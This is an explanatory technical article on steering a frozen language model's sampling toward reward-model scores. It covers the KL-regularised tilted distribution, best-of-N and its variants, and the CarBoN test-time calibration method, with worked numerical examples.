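# Steering language model sampling toward high-reward outputs without retraining or labels

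## What does it mean to steer a language model's sampling toward reward?

A language model writes by drawing one short piece of text after another from a probability distribution. Steering its sampling toward reward means changing that distribution so that text a separate scoring model rates highly comes up more often, while leaving the language model itself unchanged. Much of this work concerns mathematics problems, where anyone can check the final answer, and the behaviour of chatbots, where the score represents helpfulness or harmlessness.

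In *CarBoN*, Tang, Chen and Cavallaro (2025) asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model with about one billion parameters, how many positive whole numbers divide 196. The answer is 3 × 3 = 9, because 196 = 2² × 7² and a divisor can contain zero, one or two factors of each prime. When the model had to write the exponent of 7, the correct "2" had a probability of 81.7% and the wrong "7" had 18.2%. The model would therefore go wrong there in more than one attempt in six.

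A separate scorer, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, rated each step of the small model's solutions from 0 to 1. Scores stayed high on a sound attempt but fell to 0.01 on one with a logical error in the second step. Tang and colleagues sampled a batch of attempts, kept those with the highest scores, and used them to fit a small correction to the language model's output. Applying part of that correction raised the probability of "2" to 86.0% and lowered that of "7" to 13.1%. Nobody supplied the answer, 9, and the Llama model's parameters did not change. This example, chosen to illustrate the method, includes all the important parts, though the gain is about four percentage points at one position.

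### From logits to a whole answer

A language model draws tokens, which are words or parts of words. English tokens mostly correspond to whole words, but tokens in other languages tend to be smaller. In *Speech and Language Processing*, for example, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of twelve words.

At each position the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total:

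$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

where $u_i$ is the logit of token $i$. A program then draws a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the model is worse at factorising than the one above, so it gives the wrong token, "7", the highest probability. The numbers are invented.

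| Token | Logit | Probability | After adding 1.5 to the logit of "2" | Temperature 0.5, nothing added | Temperature 2, nothing added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "7" | 2 | 66.5% | 35.9% | 86.7% | 50.6% |
| "2" | 1 | 24.5% | 59.2% | 11.7% | 30.7% |
| "4" | 0 | 9.0% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 18.6% |

Only the logit of "2" changed in the fourth column, but all three probabilities changed because the total in the denominator grew. The probability of "7" fell by nearly half even though its logit stayed the same. Adding 1.5 to the logit of "2" multiplies its odds against either "7" or "4" by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, and leaves the odds between "7" and "4" unchanged.

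The last two columns show temperature, an older and cruder adjustment. Every logit is divided by the temperature before the softmax; values below one concentrate probability on the likely tokens, and values above one spread it out. In a four-token example from Jurafsky and Martin, the most likely token has a probability of 44% at temperature 1, 59% at 0.5 and 95% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes always taking the most likely token, which produces generic and repetitive text. It also gives the same answer every time, so it is useless for generating many different attempts at a problem. Temperature can never change the order of the tokens, so when the most likely token is wrong, as in the table, lowering the temperature makes that token even more likely. Adding to the logits can put another token first.

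The correction in the divisors example was milder than the one in the table. Based on the percentages, the gap between the logits of "2" and "7" (after any division by temperature) grew by about 0.38. Because the correction shifts the whole vocabulary at once, the combined probability of all the other tokens also changed, from 0.1% to 0.9%.

The probability of a complete answer follows by multiplication. Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, a survey of methods for generating text, write it in the standard way, which with $L$ for the number of tokens reads

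$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $y_t$ its token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ everything written before that position. Small changes in the token probabilities compound because they are multiplied together. If an answer has five places as risky as the exponent of 7, each with an 81.7% chance of going well, all five go well 36% of the time. Raising each chance to 86.0% increases this to 47%. Each token also depends on those before it, so an early mistake can affect the probabilities of all later tokens.

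### Scoring an answer

A rollout is one complete sampled answer, together with the reasoning that leads up to it. A reward model is a separate model that takes a question and a rollout and returns a number for the rollout's quality. In mathematics and programming, this number often represents the probability that the answer is correct, and people then tend to call the model a verifier. Here, "verifier" means whatever does the scoring at sampling time.

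The scorer in the divisors example is a process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning separately. Qwen, the Alibaba group behind the model, publishes code with it that returns a list with one probability per step. To turn this list into a single score, one could multiply the probabilities together or take the lowest. Tang and colleagues instead use the last step's score, citing evidence that this works better than either for process reward models trained the way this one was. Their choice makes sense only if an early error lowers the scores of later steps, as it did in the divisors example, where the scores stayed low from the second step to the end.

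A score only approximates what the user wants. Welleck and colleagues describe two levels of approximation. The user has some measure of what is acceptable, usually unstated. A reward function is a proxy for that measure, and a learned scorer is a proxy for the reward function. "True reward" commonly refers to the quality the user cares about, and "proxy reward" to the number the computer produces, which every method here tries to increase.

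The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N, which draws N rollouts, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. Researchers were already using it in 2005, before large language models, to choose among candidate parses of a sentence. The compute required grows in proportion to N. The method needs only the model's text, so it works even with a commercial model that customers can reach only over the internet. It is also wasteful, since it discards 63 of every 64 rollouts when N is 64. Tang and colleagues started out suspecting that the discarded rollouts, which have already been generated and scored, contain information about where the good answers lie.

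### Where the reward can act

Best-of-N doesn't change the model's probabilities. Developers more often use reward earlier, in training, where it changes the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine every logit. Jurafsky and Martin divide building a modern language model into four stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, and in instruction tuning it learns from examples of instructions and responses. The last two stages use reward. Preference alignment trains the model to produce the responses that people, or another model, preferred, and reinforcement learning then trains it on problems with a clear right answer.

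The term "base model" has two meanings. Jurafsky and Martin use it for a model that has only been pretrained. In work on steering, it means the frozen model whose sampling someone wants to change, often called the "reference policy", and that model may well have been through all four training stages. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for example, can be a base model in this second sense even though it has had instruction tuning.

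Training a model with reward is expensive, but afterward each answer takes no more computation than before. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that a developer may have to repeat this training for each application, user population, or change in safety requirements. The expense of repeated training is the main practical argument for using the reward while the model is answering questions instead.

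Selection applies reward to finished answers. Its simplest form is best-of-N, which samples N answers and returns the one with the highest reward. Welleck and colleagues report a result from AlpacaFarm, a 2023 test bed for learning from preferences, in which choosing the best of 1,024 answers with a reward model was competitive with ordinary generation from a model trained on human feedback. This requires generating 1,024 answers to return one. Selection also cannot return an answer that the model never sampled. If the base model gives correct solutions a total probability of one in ten thousand, a batch of 64 samples has less than a 1% chance of containing a correct solution, no matter how good the scorer is.

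Steering, in the strict sense, changes the probabilities from which the tokens come, so that the rollouts themselves are different. The most direct version brings in the reward at every token. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) describes this token-level approach as a prominent one in the field, and Chittepu and colleagues give its general form. To the log-probability of each candidate token one adds a weight $w$ times the reward of the text so far with that token attached, and then applies the softmax:

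$$\text{score}(y_t) = \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) + w\, r(x, y_{1:t})$$

A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that all tokens at that position share, so the rule is the same operation as in the table above, except that the reward determines how much to add to each logit. This version needs a scorer that can rate unfinished text, which is a demanding requirement.

Tang and colleagues instead score only complete rollouts. They fit the correction to the best of them and use it to steer the model as it writes a second batch, then select the final answer from both batches by score. They call the fitting "test-time calibration". Calibration usually means making a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right, but here it means adjusting the logits so that sampling produces high-scoring text more often, whether or not the resulting probabilities are accurate.

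The paper uses a toy problem to show why this kind of feedback might help. A program has to find a number between 0 and 10,000 by repeatedly halving the interval, which takes 13.3 steps on average. If it can test 16 points before each step and receive a noisy reading of how near each one is to the target, the number of steps falls by as much as 74%, to about three and a half. This is suggestive, but three and a half steps at 16 readings each require more than fifty readings, so the method is worthwhile only when a reading takes little computation compared with a step. Best-of-N has to score its rollouts anyway, which strengthens the analogy. However, a noisy measure of distance to the right answer is a much more helpful signal than a verifier's score for a half-correct proof.

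Selection and steering often share a name. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) calls both "inference-time alignment" because neither updates the model's parameters. This is reasonable from the user's side, since best-of-N selection also shifts the distribution of the text the user sees. Theorists usually aim for a shift that multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward. The difference is considerable for whoever builds the system, because steering generally requires access to the logits. Anyone can compute logits for a model with public weights, but a customer of a closed model may receive only text.

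### What "without retraining" and "without labels" claim

"Without retraining" means that the base model's weights stay unchanged, but the procedure can still involve other kinds of learning. Tang and colleagues run 100 optimisation steps for every question to fit a correction that applies only to that question. Their scorer is also a trained model, with roughly seven times as many parameters as the smallest model it is used with. Welleck and colleagues describe a 2023 method, inference-time policy adapters, in which reinforcement learning trains a second language model, whose probabilities are multiplied by those of the frozen base model. This method technically counts as "without retraining" because the base model doesn't change, but it requires the kind of training run that most people adopt these methods to avoid.

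"Without labels" means that no part of the procedure uses the correct answer to the question at hand, either to fit the correction or to choose the final answer. Labels for other questions may still be used. For example, Tang and colleagues chose the temperature for their uncorrected baseline, 0.8, by trying a range of values on the training portion of MATH, a collection of competition problems with solutions. Human judgments can also enter through the reward model, since developers commonly train such models on people's preferences between pairs of answers. Most existing theory leaves out this training and assumes a reward model of some stated accuracy. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* instead includes learning the reward in the problem, and examines which rewards can be learned at all from a finite set of preferences.

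## Which distribution is the steering trying to reach?

If high reward were the only aim, the best distribution would always return the single highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that even a reward that captured human preferences perfectly would not prevent it. A user who asked for ten short stories would get the same one ten times. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and program code in which training on reward alone made text less fluent or more repetitive. The usual remedy is to penalise every departure from the base model.

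### The objective and its solution

The price is the KL divergence. For a new distribution $q$ over complete answers and the base model's distribution $p$, with the question held fixed,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

It is the average, over answers drawn from $q$, of the logarithm of how much more likely $q$ makes them than $p$ did. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Steering then looks for the $q$ that maximises

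$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ and $\beta$, a positive number, sets how much extra reward must pay for one nat of departure. Some papers instead set a ceiling on the divergence and maximise reward beneath it. *ExpBoN* (2026), which proposes a variant of best-of-N, does so, and notes that the solution has been known in information theory since work by Imre Csiszár in 1975. The two versions lead to the same family of distributions, with the height of the ceiling determining $\beta$.

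The solution takes only a rearrangement, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out in a few lines. Write the reward as $r(y) = \beta \log e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and bring both terms under one sum:

$$J(q) = -\beta \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is positive but does not sum to one, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing it by its total makes it one:

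$$q^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Substituting $Z q^*(y)$ for the denominator gives

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The first term does not depend on $q$. The second is never positive and is zero only when $q = q^*$. So $q^*$ is the unique best distribution, and the objective's value there is $\beta \log Z$. This tilted distribution multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward and then rescales the results.

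The table below is for a question with only four possible answers. At $\beta = 0.5$, the first answer has weight $0.50 \times e^{0.2/0.5} = 0.746$, and the others have weights 1.815, 0.334 and 0.369. The weights add up to $Z = 3.264$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the fifth column.

| Answer | Base probability | Reward | β = 5 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
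| B | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
| Average reward | 0.48 | | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| KL from base, in nats | 0 | | 0.002 | 0.22 | 1.12 | 2.76 |

A large $\beta$ leaves the base model almost unchanged, and as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the probability goes to the output with the highest reward. B stays more likely than D until $\beta$ falls below about 0.056, because the base model makes B six times as likely as D and D's reward is only 0.1 higher. The first 0.22 gain in average reward adds 0.22 nats of divergence from the base model, while lowering $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.02 raises average reward by only 0.07 and adds 1.64 nats.

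*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that the tilted distribution can leave the base model with too much influence. In its example, a model gives a politically slanted answer with probability 0.9 and a neutral one with probability 0.1, and the user values them at 1 and 2. With $\beta = 1$, the tilted distribution still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. Changing the rewards to 0 and 3 would lower that to 31%. With only two answers, this is the same as dividing $\beta$ by three, so the example alone shows only that $\beta$ was too large. The paper's general result is that, among all rewards between zero and some maximum, the one that serves the user best gives the maximum to every answer above a threshold and zero to those below it. The threshold differs from question to question, and no single setting of $\beta$ can reproduce the effect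 of this reward.

### The tilt as an update on evidence

The formula for $q^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Korbak and colleagues interpret the base model as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the tilted distribution as the posterior. This interpretation is literal if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive and $\beta$ is 1. Then $e^{r(y)}$ is that probability, and $q^*$ is exactly the base model's distribution given that the text is inoffensive.

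Other rewards fit the Bayesian reading less well. A process reward model returns something like a probability of correctness, $s$. Bayes' rule would weight each answer by $s$, which means setting the reward to $\log s$. An answer scored 1 would then gain a factor of 100 over one scored 0.01. Using $s$ directly as the reward, with $\beta = 0.5$, gives a factor of only about 7. Both choices give a valid tilted distribution, but only the one with $\log s$ conditions on the answer being right. The Bayesian reading also doesn't determine $\beta$, and Korbak and colleagues concede that it offers limited guidance on settings of this kind.

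Reinforcement learning from human feedback commonly maximises the same $J$ by adjusting the model's weights. Since $J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$, every improvement in $J$ brings the trained model closer to $q^*$, as far as the network can represent it. Korbak and colleagues describe this as variational inference, the standard technique of approximating a posterior by the nearest member of a convenient family of distributions. Methods that leave the weights alone correspond to the other standard technique, sampling from the posterior without building a model of it. Training and steering can therefore have the same target and differ only in how they approach it. Either can fail in two distinct ways. The target may be wrong because the reward doesn't capture what people want, or the method may not reach the target.

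### The exact rule for the next token

The tilted distribution concerns whole answers, whereas a language model writes one token at a time. To sample from $q^*$ in that way, one needs the probability of each next token under $q^*$. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, give the general form. Let $y_{1:t}$ be the first $t$ tokens, and define

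$$\psi(y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\middle|\, y_{1:t}\right]$$

This is the average exponentiated reward of all the ways in which the base model might finish the text, weighted by their probabilities. The probability of the prefix $y_{1:t}$ under $q^*$ is the sum of $q^*$ over every answer that begins with it, which comes to $p(y_{1:t})\,\psi(y_{1:t})/Z$. Dividing this by the same expression for the prefix that is one token shorter cancels $Z$ and leaves

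$$q^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) = p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\;\frac{\psi(y_{1:t})}{\psi(y_{<t})}$$

The exact correction adds $\log \psi(y_{1:t})$ to the logit of each candidate token. The denominator is the same for every candidate, so it cancels in the softmax. A common rule instead adds a multiple of the reward for the text so far. This is exact only if the multiple is $1/\beta$ and the reward equals $\beta \log \psi$, up to a constant shared by all candidates. A score for how good the text looks so far can be far from $\beta \log \psi$.

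Suppose that, of the four answers, A and D begin with the word "So", and B and C begin with "Let". The base model writes "So" with probability 0.55. At $\beta = 0.5$, $\psi$ is 2.03 after "So" and 4.77 after "Let", because most texts that begin with "So" end in the poor answer A. The exact rule therefore lowers the probability of "So" to 0.34, even though the best answer, D, begins with it.

Exponentiating the average reward expected after each word is simpler than using $\psi$, but it can be very inaccurate when $\beta$ is small. The averages are 0.27 after "So" and 0.73 after "Let". At $\beta = 0.5$ the shortcut gives "So" a probability of 0.33, which is close to the exact value. At $\beta = 0.1$ it gives 0.01, while the exact probability is 0.31. The exact calculation averages the exponentials of the rewards, which gives a rare, excellent continuation, here D, much more weight than it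 has in the average reward.

The rule is easier to picture when the requirement is yes-or-no. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) studies text that has to obey a formal grammar, such as the syntax of a programming language, and proves that $\psi$ then becomes the probability that the base model will finish with a valid text, given what it has written so far. Programs often enforce a grammar by forbidding only tokens that would make a valid ending impossible. This guarantees validity but distorts the distribution, because it treats a token after which almost every ending is invalid the same as one after which almost every ending is valid.

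Computing $\psi$ exactly is infeasible for ordinary text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to write, there are $10^{500}$ continuations, and each needs a probability from the language model and a score from the reward model. $Z$ is the same sum taken from the first token, so it has even more terms, and it must be recomputed for every question. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* (2026) notes that if the exact value of every partial text were available, sampling would take time proportional to the length of the answer. Some methods train a network to estimate these values, while others avoid partial texts altogether.

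### Drawing whole answers and selecting

One can draw exact samples from a tilted distribution without knowing $Z$, so *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) goes slightly too far in calling such distributions impossible to realise in practice. The method is to draw answers from the base model and keep each with probability $e^{(r(y)-r_{\max})/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward, until one is kept. The kept answers follow $q^*$ exactly. In the four-answer example, this takes 2.3 draws on average at $\beta = 0.5$ and 19 at $\beta = 0.02$. But the number can be much larger. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, a question on which the base model does badly can need up to $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, draws on average for one answer.

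Best-of-N fixes the number of draws in advance and accepts a different distribution. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, write that distribution down for the case where no two answers have the same reward. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a single draw from the base model scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The winner scores no higher than $y$ exactly when all $N$ draws do, which has probability $F(y)^N$. Hence

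$$q_N(y) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Best-of-4 on the example returns A, B, C and D with probabilities 0.06, 0.64, 0.12 and 0.19. The average reward is 0.82, and the divergence from the base model is 0.56 nats. A tilted distribution with the same average reward would have a divergence of 0.53 nats, so best-of-4 diverges only slightly more than it needs to.

However, best-of-N uses only the order of the rewards, not their size. If B's reward dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, best-of-N would return B just as often, but B would be far less likely under the tilted distribution.

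For years papers gave the divergence of best-of-N from the base model as

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

which is 0.64 nats for $N = 4$, 3.17 for $N = 64$ and 4.55 for $N = 256$. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is an upper bound and not, as the literature had assumed, the exact value. Their counterexample has two equally likely answers. However large $N$ becomes, best-of-N can do no more than always return the better one, which costs $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit.

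The formula is nearly exact when the same answer is unlikely to turn up twice among the $N$ draws. If no answer has a base probability above one in a million and the scores are all different, the error at $N = 64$ is below 0.01 nats by their bound. Long rollouts with finely graded scores come close to meeting these conditions. A right-or-wrong reward fails the second one because it has only two scores, and the divergence can then never exceed $\log(1/c)$, where $c$ is the probability that the base model is right.

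Suppose rewards are continuous, and let $u$ be an answer's percentile, the fraction of the base model's answers that score below it. Best-of-N multiplies the answer's base probability by $N u^{N-1} = N e^{(N-1)\log u}$. This is an exponential tilt with $\beta = 1/(N-1)$, but its reward is $\log u$ instead of the scorer's own reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) proves that best-of-N equals the tilted distribution if and only if the reward is such a logarithm, up to scaling and a constant. There is no reason to expect the rewards from real scorers to have this form.

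The mismatch may be small in practice. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) ran numerical experiments in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* with random distributions over more than 1,000 possible outputs. They found that best-of-N was always within 0.01 nats of the tilted distribution with the same divergence budget, for every $N$ up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the distance could be larger but stayed below 0.5. They also proved that the two methods agree in the limit of long texts if the tokens are independent of one another. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to texts in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones.

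These limit theorems have little bearing on solving mathematics problems. They require $N$ to grow exponentially with the length of the text. At a budget of 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer needs about 22,000 samples. The distance per token vanishes in the limit, but the total distance may remain. The theorems also require the reward to be a sum of local contributions, and the correctness of a final answer is not such a sum.

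The comparison also depends on what one wants to maximise. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) measures success by win rate, meaning how often a method's answer beats a competing one. By that measure, it finds best-of-N optimal up to a logarithmic factor among methods that only sample and score, although best-of-N is suboptimal for average reward. With right-or-wrong rewards, average reward is a special case of win rate, which favours best-of-N on problems with a checkable answer.

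#### Soft best-of-N

One way to bring the size of the rewards back in is to replace the maximum by a lottery. Soft best-of-N, which Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, introduced, draws $N$ answers as before and then picks answer $i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{r(y_i)/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{r(y_j)/\beta}}$$

The rule is a softmax over finished answers. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it becomes ordinary best-of-N. For very large $\beta$, it picks among the $N$ answers at random, which is equivalent to sampling from the base model. The rule omits the base probability $p(y)$ because likely answers already turn up more often among the $N$ samples. The sum in the denominator, divided by $N$, estimates the unknown $Z$.

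As $N$ grows the estimate improves, and the procedure approaches $q^*$ itself. Verdun and colleagues show that the remaining divergence shrinks in proportion to $1/N$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q^*\,\|\,q_{N,\beta}) \le \log\!\left(1 + \frac{C-1}{N}\right), \qquad C = \sum_y \frac{q^*(y)^2}{p(y)}$$

They state the bound in an equivalent form, using the variability of $e^{r/\beta}$. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) call $C$ coverage in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*. $C$ is 1 when the target equals the base model, and it grows as the target puts more probability on answers that the base model rarely gives. For the four answers at $\beta = 0.5$, $C$ is 1.46, so the bound is 0.11 nats with four samples and 0.007 with 64.

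Smaller values of $\beta$ need more samples for the same guarantee. If we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, 64 samples guarantee a divergence below 0.1 nats only for $\beta$ above about 0.30. Plain best-of-N, the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero, has no such guarantee. Verdun and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that have probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. In this example, best-of-N gives a noticeably worse tradeoff between reward and divergence than the tilted distribution until $N$ reaches about 50.

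The two procedures also respond differently to extra computation. For rewards between 0 and 1, Aminian and colleagues bound the divergence of soft best-of-N from the base model by

$$\log\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

This never exceeds $1/\beta$, or 2 nats at $\beta = 0.5$, however many samples one draws. In plain best-of-N, by contrast, drawing more samples both uses more compute and pushes harder towards high reward, which is risky unless the scorer is perfect.

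#### Best-of-Poisson

Soft best-of-N has two settings to choose, $N$ and $\beta$. Khalaf and colleagues' best-of-Poisson has only one, $\mu$. It draws $n'$ from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, then runs ordinary best-of-N with $N = n' + 1$. Adding one ensures that there is an output to return when $n' = 0$.

The randomness helps because it turns powers into exponentials. Given $n'$, all the draws fall below percentile $u$ with probability $u \cdot u^{n'}$. Averaging over the Poisson distribution turns this into $u\,e^{-\mu(1-u)}$, and differentiating gives the density of the returned percentile:

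$$(1+\mu u)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

If the reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the tilted distribution has density proportional to $e^{u/\beta}$. The two have nearly the same shape, apart from the slowly varying factor $1 + \mu u$.

Khalaf and colleagues report that best-of-Poisson's KL divergence from the original model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible at the same average reward. Their formulas suggest the gap is even smaller. At $\mu = 5$, an average of six samples, they give a divergence of 0.8334 nats, against a minimum of 0.8329. Ordinary best-of-6 has a divergence of 0.958 nats, against a minimum of 0.947 for its own average reward. Best-of-Poisson is therefore closer to optimal, but the gap for ordinary best-of-6 was already small enough that it hardly matters.

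The assumption of uniform rewards matters more than the choice between these two methods. Replacing each score with its percentile always makes rewards roughly uniform, and Khalaf and colleagues consider that this loses little generality. But it changes the target, because tilting by percentile treats the step from the 50th to the 60th percentile the same as the step from the 90th to the 100th, regardless of the original scores. Best-of-Poisson is nearly optimal for that target and, like best-of-N, does not use the sizes of the original scores.

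### Separate weights for the model and the reward

In the usual objective $\beta$ is the only dial, and it sets the influence of the reward relative to a base model taken exactly as it is. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, add a second dial. Writing $\gamma$ for the strength of the reward, which plays the part of $1/\beta$, their target is

$$q_{\alpha,\gamma}(y) = \frac{p(y)^{\alpha}\,e^{\gamma r(y)}}{C_{\alpha,\gamma}}$$

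where $C_{\alpha,\gamma}$ again makes the probabilities sum to one. It solves the same kind of problem as before, with $\gamma r(y) + (\alpha-1)\log p(y)$ in place of the reward and a price of one per nat. In effect, $\alpha$ above one pays the model for answers that it already considers likely. Setting $\alpha = 1$ recovers the ordinary tilt. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the reward and, for $\alpha$ above one, leaves the power distribution, which needs no scorer at all. A negative $\gamma$ turns the reward upside down.

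Setting $\alpha = 2$ and $\gamma = 2$ gives answers A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.38, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.02. Compared with the ordinary tilt at $\beta = 0.5$, B's probability hardly changes, A regains much of the probability it lost under that tilt, and D's probability drops close to zero. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the model's probabilities or the scorer's rewards are more trustworthy when the two disagree. One can sample approximately from the new target by drawing answers from the base model and running soft best-of-N with the combined reward.

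Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested the two weights on multiple-choice science questions, using LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text, and an artificial scorer whose accuracy they could set. Each question had at most five possible answers, so they could compute the target exactly. The best $\alpha$ was close to zero when the scorer was very accurate and larger when it was mediocre. When the scorer's accuracy fell below about 40%, roughly the level of guessing, the best $\gamma$ was negative, because a scorer that is reliably wrong still provides information. They needed 200 questions with known answers to find these weights, so choosing the target required labels, although the sampling afterwards did not.

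## How can a frozen model's logits be fitted to its own best samples?

Test-time calibration uses the scores of a first batch of answers to change the probabilities used to sample a second, whereas best-of-N only selects among finished answers. Tang and colleagues call the version built on best-of-N "CarBoN" (Calibrated Best-of-N). They posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in December 2026, with a new theoretical argument and a new title, *Test-Time Calibration for Parallel Sampling in LLM Reasoning*.

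### The procedure

With a budget of N = 64 rollouts for one question, the program does the following:

1. It draws N₁ = 32 rollouts from the base model at temperature 0.8.
2. It scores each of them with the process reward model.
3. It keeps the k = 8 rollouts with the highest scores, and stores the logits that the model computed at every position in them.
4. It fits a shift vector δ and a temperature T to those eight rollouts.
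5. It draws N₂ = 32 more rollouts using the fitted δ and T, and scores them too.
6. It chooses the final answer from all 64.

For other budgets, N₁ and N₂ are each half of N, and k is a quarter of N₁. The method uses the same number of rollouts and scores as ordinary best-of-64 and adds only the fitting in step 4.

The correction acts on the last stage of the model's computation. At each position the network condenses the text so far into a hidden state $h_t$, which in Llama-3.2-1B is a list of 2,048 numbers. It multiplies this by an output matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and the product $g_t = W h_t$ is the list of logits. CarBoN adds δ to the hidden state just before that multiplication and divides by T just after it:

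$$p_{\delta,T}(\cdot \mid y_{<t}, x) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{W(h_t+\delta)}{T}\right) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t + W\delta}{T}\right)$$

In the second form, a new δ changes only the term $W\delta$, so the program can store the logits and try many values of δ without running the network again. During the second batch, $W\delta$ is fixed, so the program computes it once and adds it to the logits at every position.

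The fit itself is maximum likelihood. It looks for the δ and T that make the selected rollouts as probable as possible, by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\delta,T) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{t} \log p_{\delta,T}(y_{i,t} \mid y_{i,<t}, x)$$

where $M$ is the total number of tokens in the $k$ rollouts. The search starts at δ = 0 and T = 0.8, which is exactly the distribution that produced the first batch. AdamW, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, then takes 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. A weight decay of 0.01, applied to δ but not to T, pulls the vector back towards zero.

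This penalty is very weak. In the usual form of AdamW, each step shrinks δ by the learning rate times the decay, or one part in 100,000, which adds up to about 0.1% over the whole fit. The small number of steps limits δ far more. AdamW typically moves each component by at most about 0.001 per step, so after 100 steps few components can be much more than 0.1 from zero.

For step 6, Tang and colleagues test two rules. One returns the rollout with the highest score. The other, weighted selection, adds up the scores of all rollouts that reach the same final answer and returns the answer with the largest total. Under weighted selection, the scorer affects the result twice, because answers it scored highly in the first batch tend to appear more often in the second and so accumulate a larger total. This helps if the scores are accurate, but otherwise compounds their errors.

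### What the fit responds to

The gradient of the loss shows which features of the selected rollouts can influence δ. Write $u = g_t + W\delta$ for the shifted logits at one position, and let $y$ be the token that the rollout contains there. The loss at that position is

$$-\frac{u_y}{T} + \log\sum_j e^{u_j/T}$$

Its derivative with respect to the logit of token $j$ is $p_j/T$ for every token other than $y$, and $(p_y - 1)/T$ for $y$ itself. Averaging over all positions and carrying the result back through $W$ gives

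$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\,W^\top(\bar p - f)$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average probability that the model gave each token across these positions, and $f$ is the share of positions at which the token appears. The optimiser moves against the gradient, so it shifts δ along $W^\top(f - \bar p)$. This raises the logits of tokens that appear in the selected rollouts more often than the model predicted, and lowers the logits of tokens that appear less often.

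The factor $W^\top$ complicates this slightly. Writing $w_v$ for the row of $W$ that belongs to token $v$, a small plain gradient step changes the logit of $v$ in proportion to

$$\sum_j (w_v \cdot w_j)\,(f_j - \bar p_j)$$

A token therefore also rises when its row points in a similar direction to the rows of other tokens that the model underpredicted.

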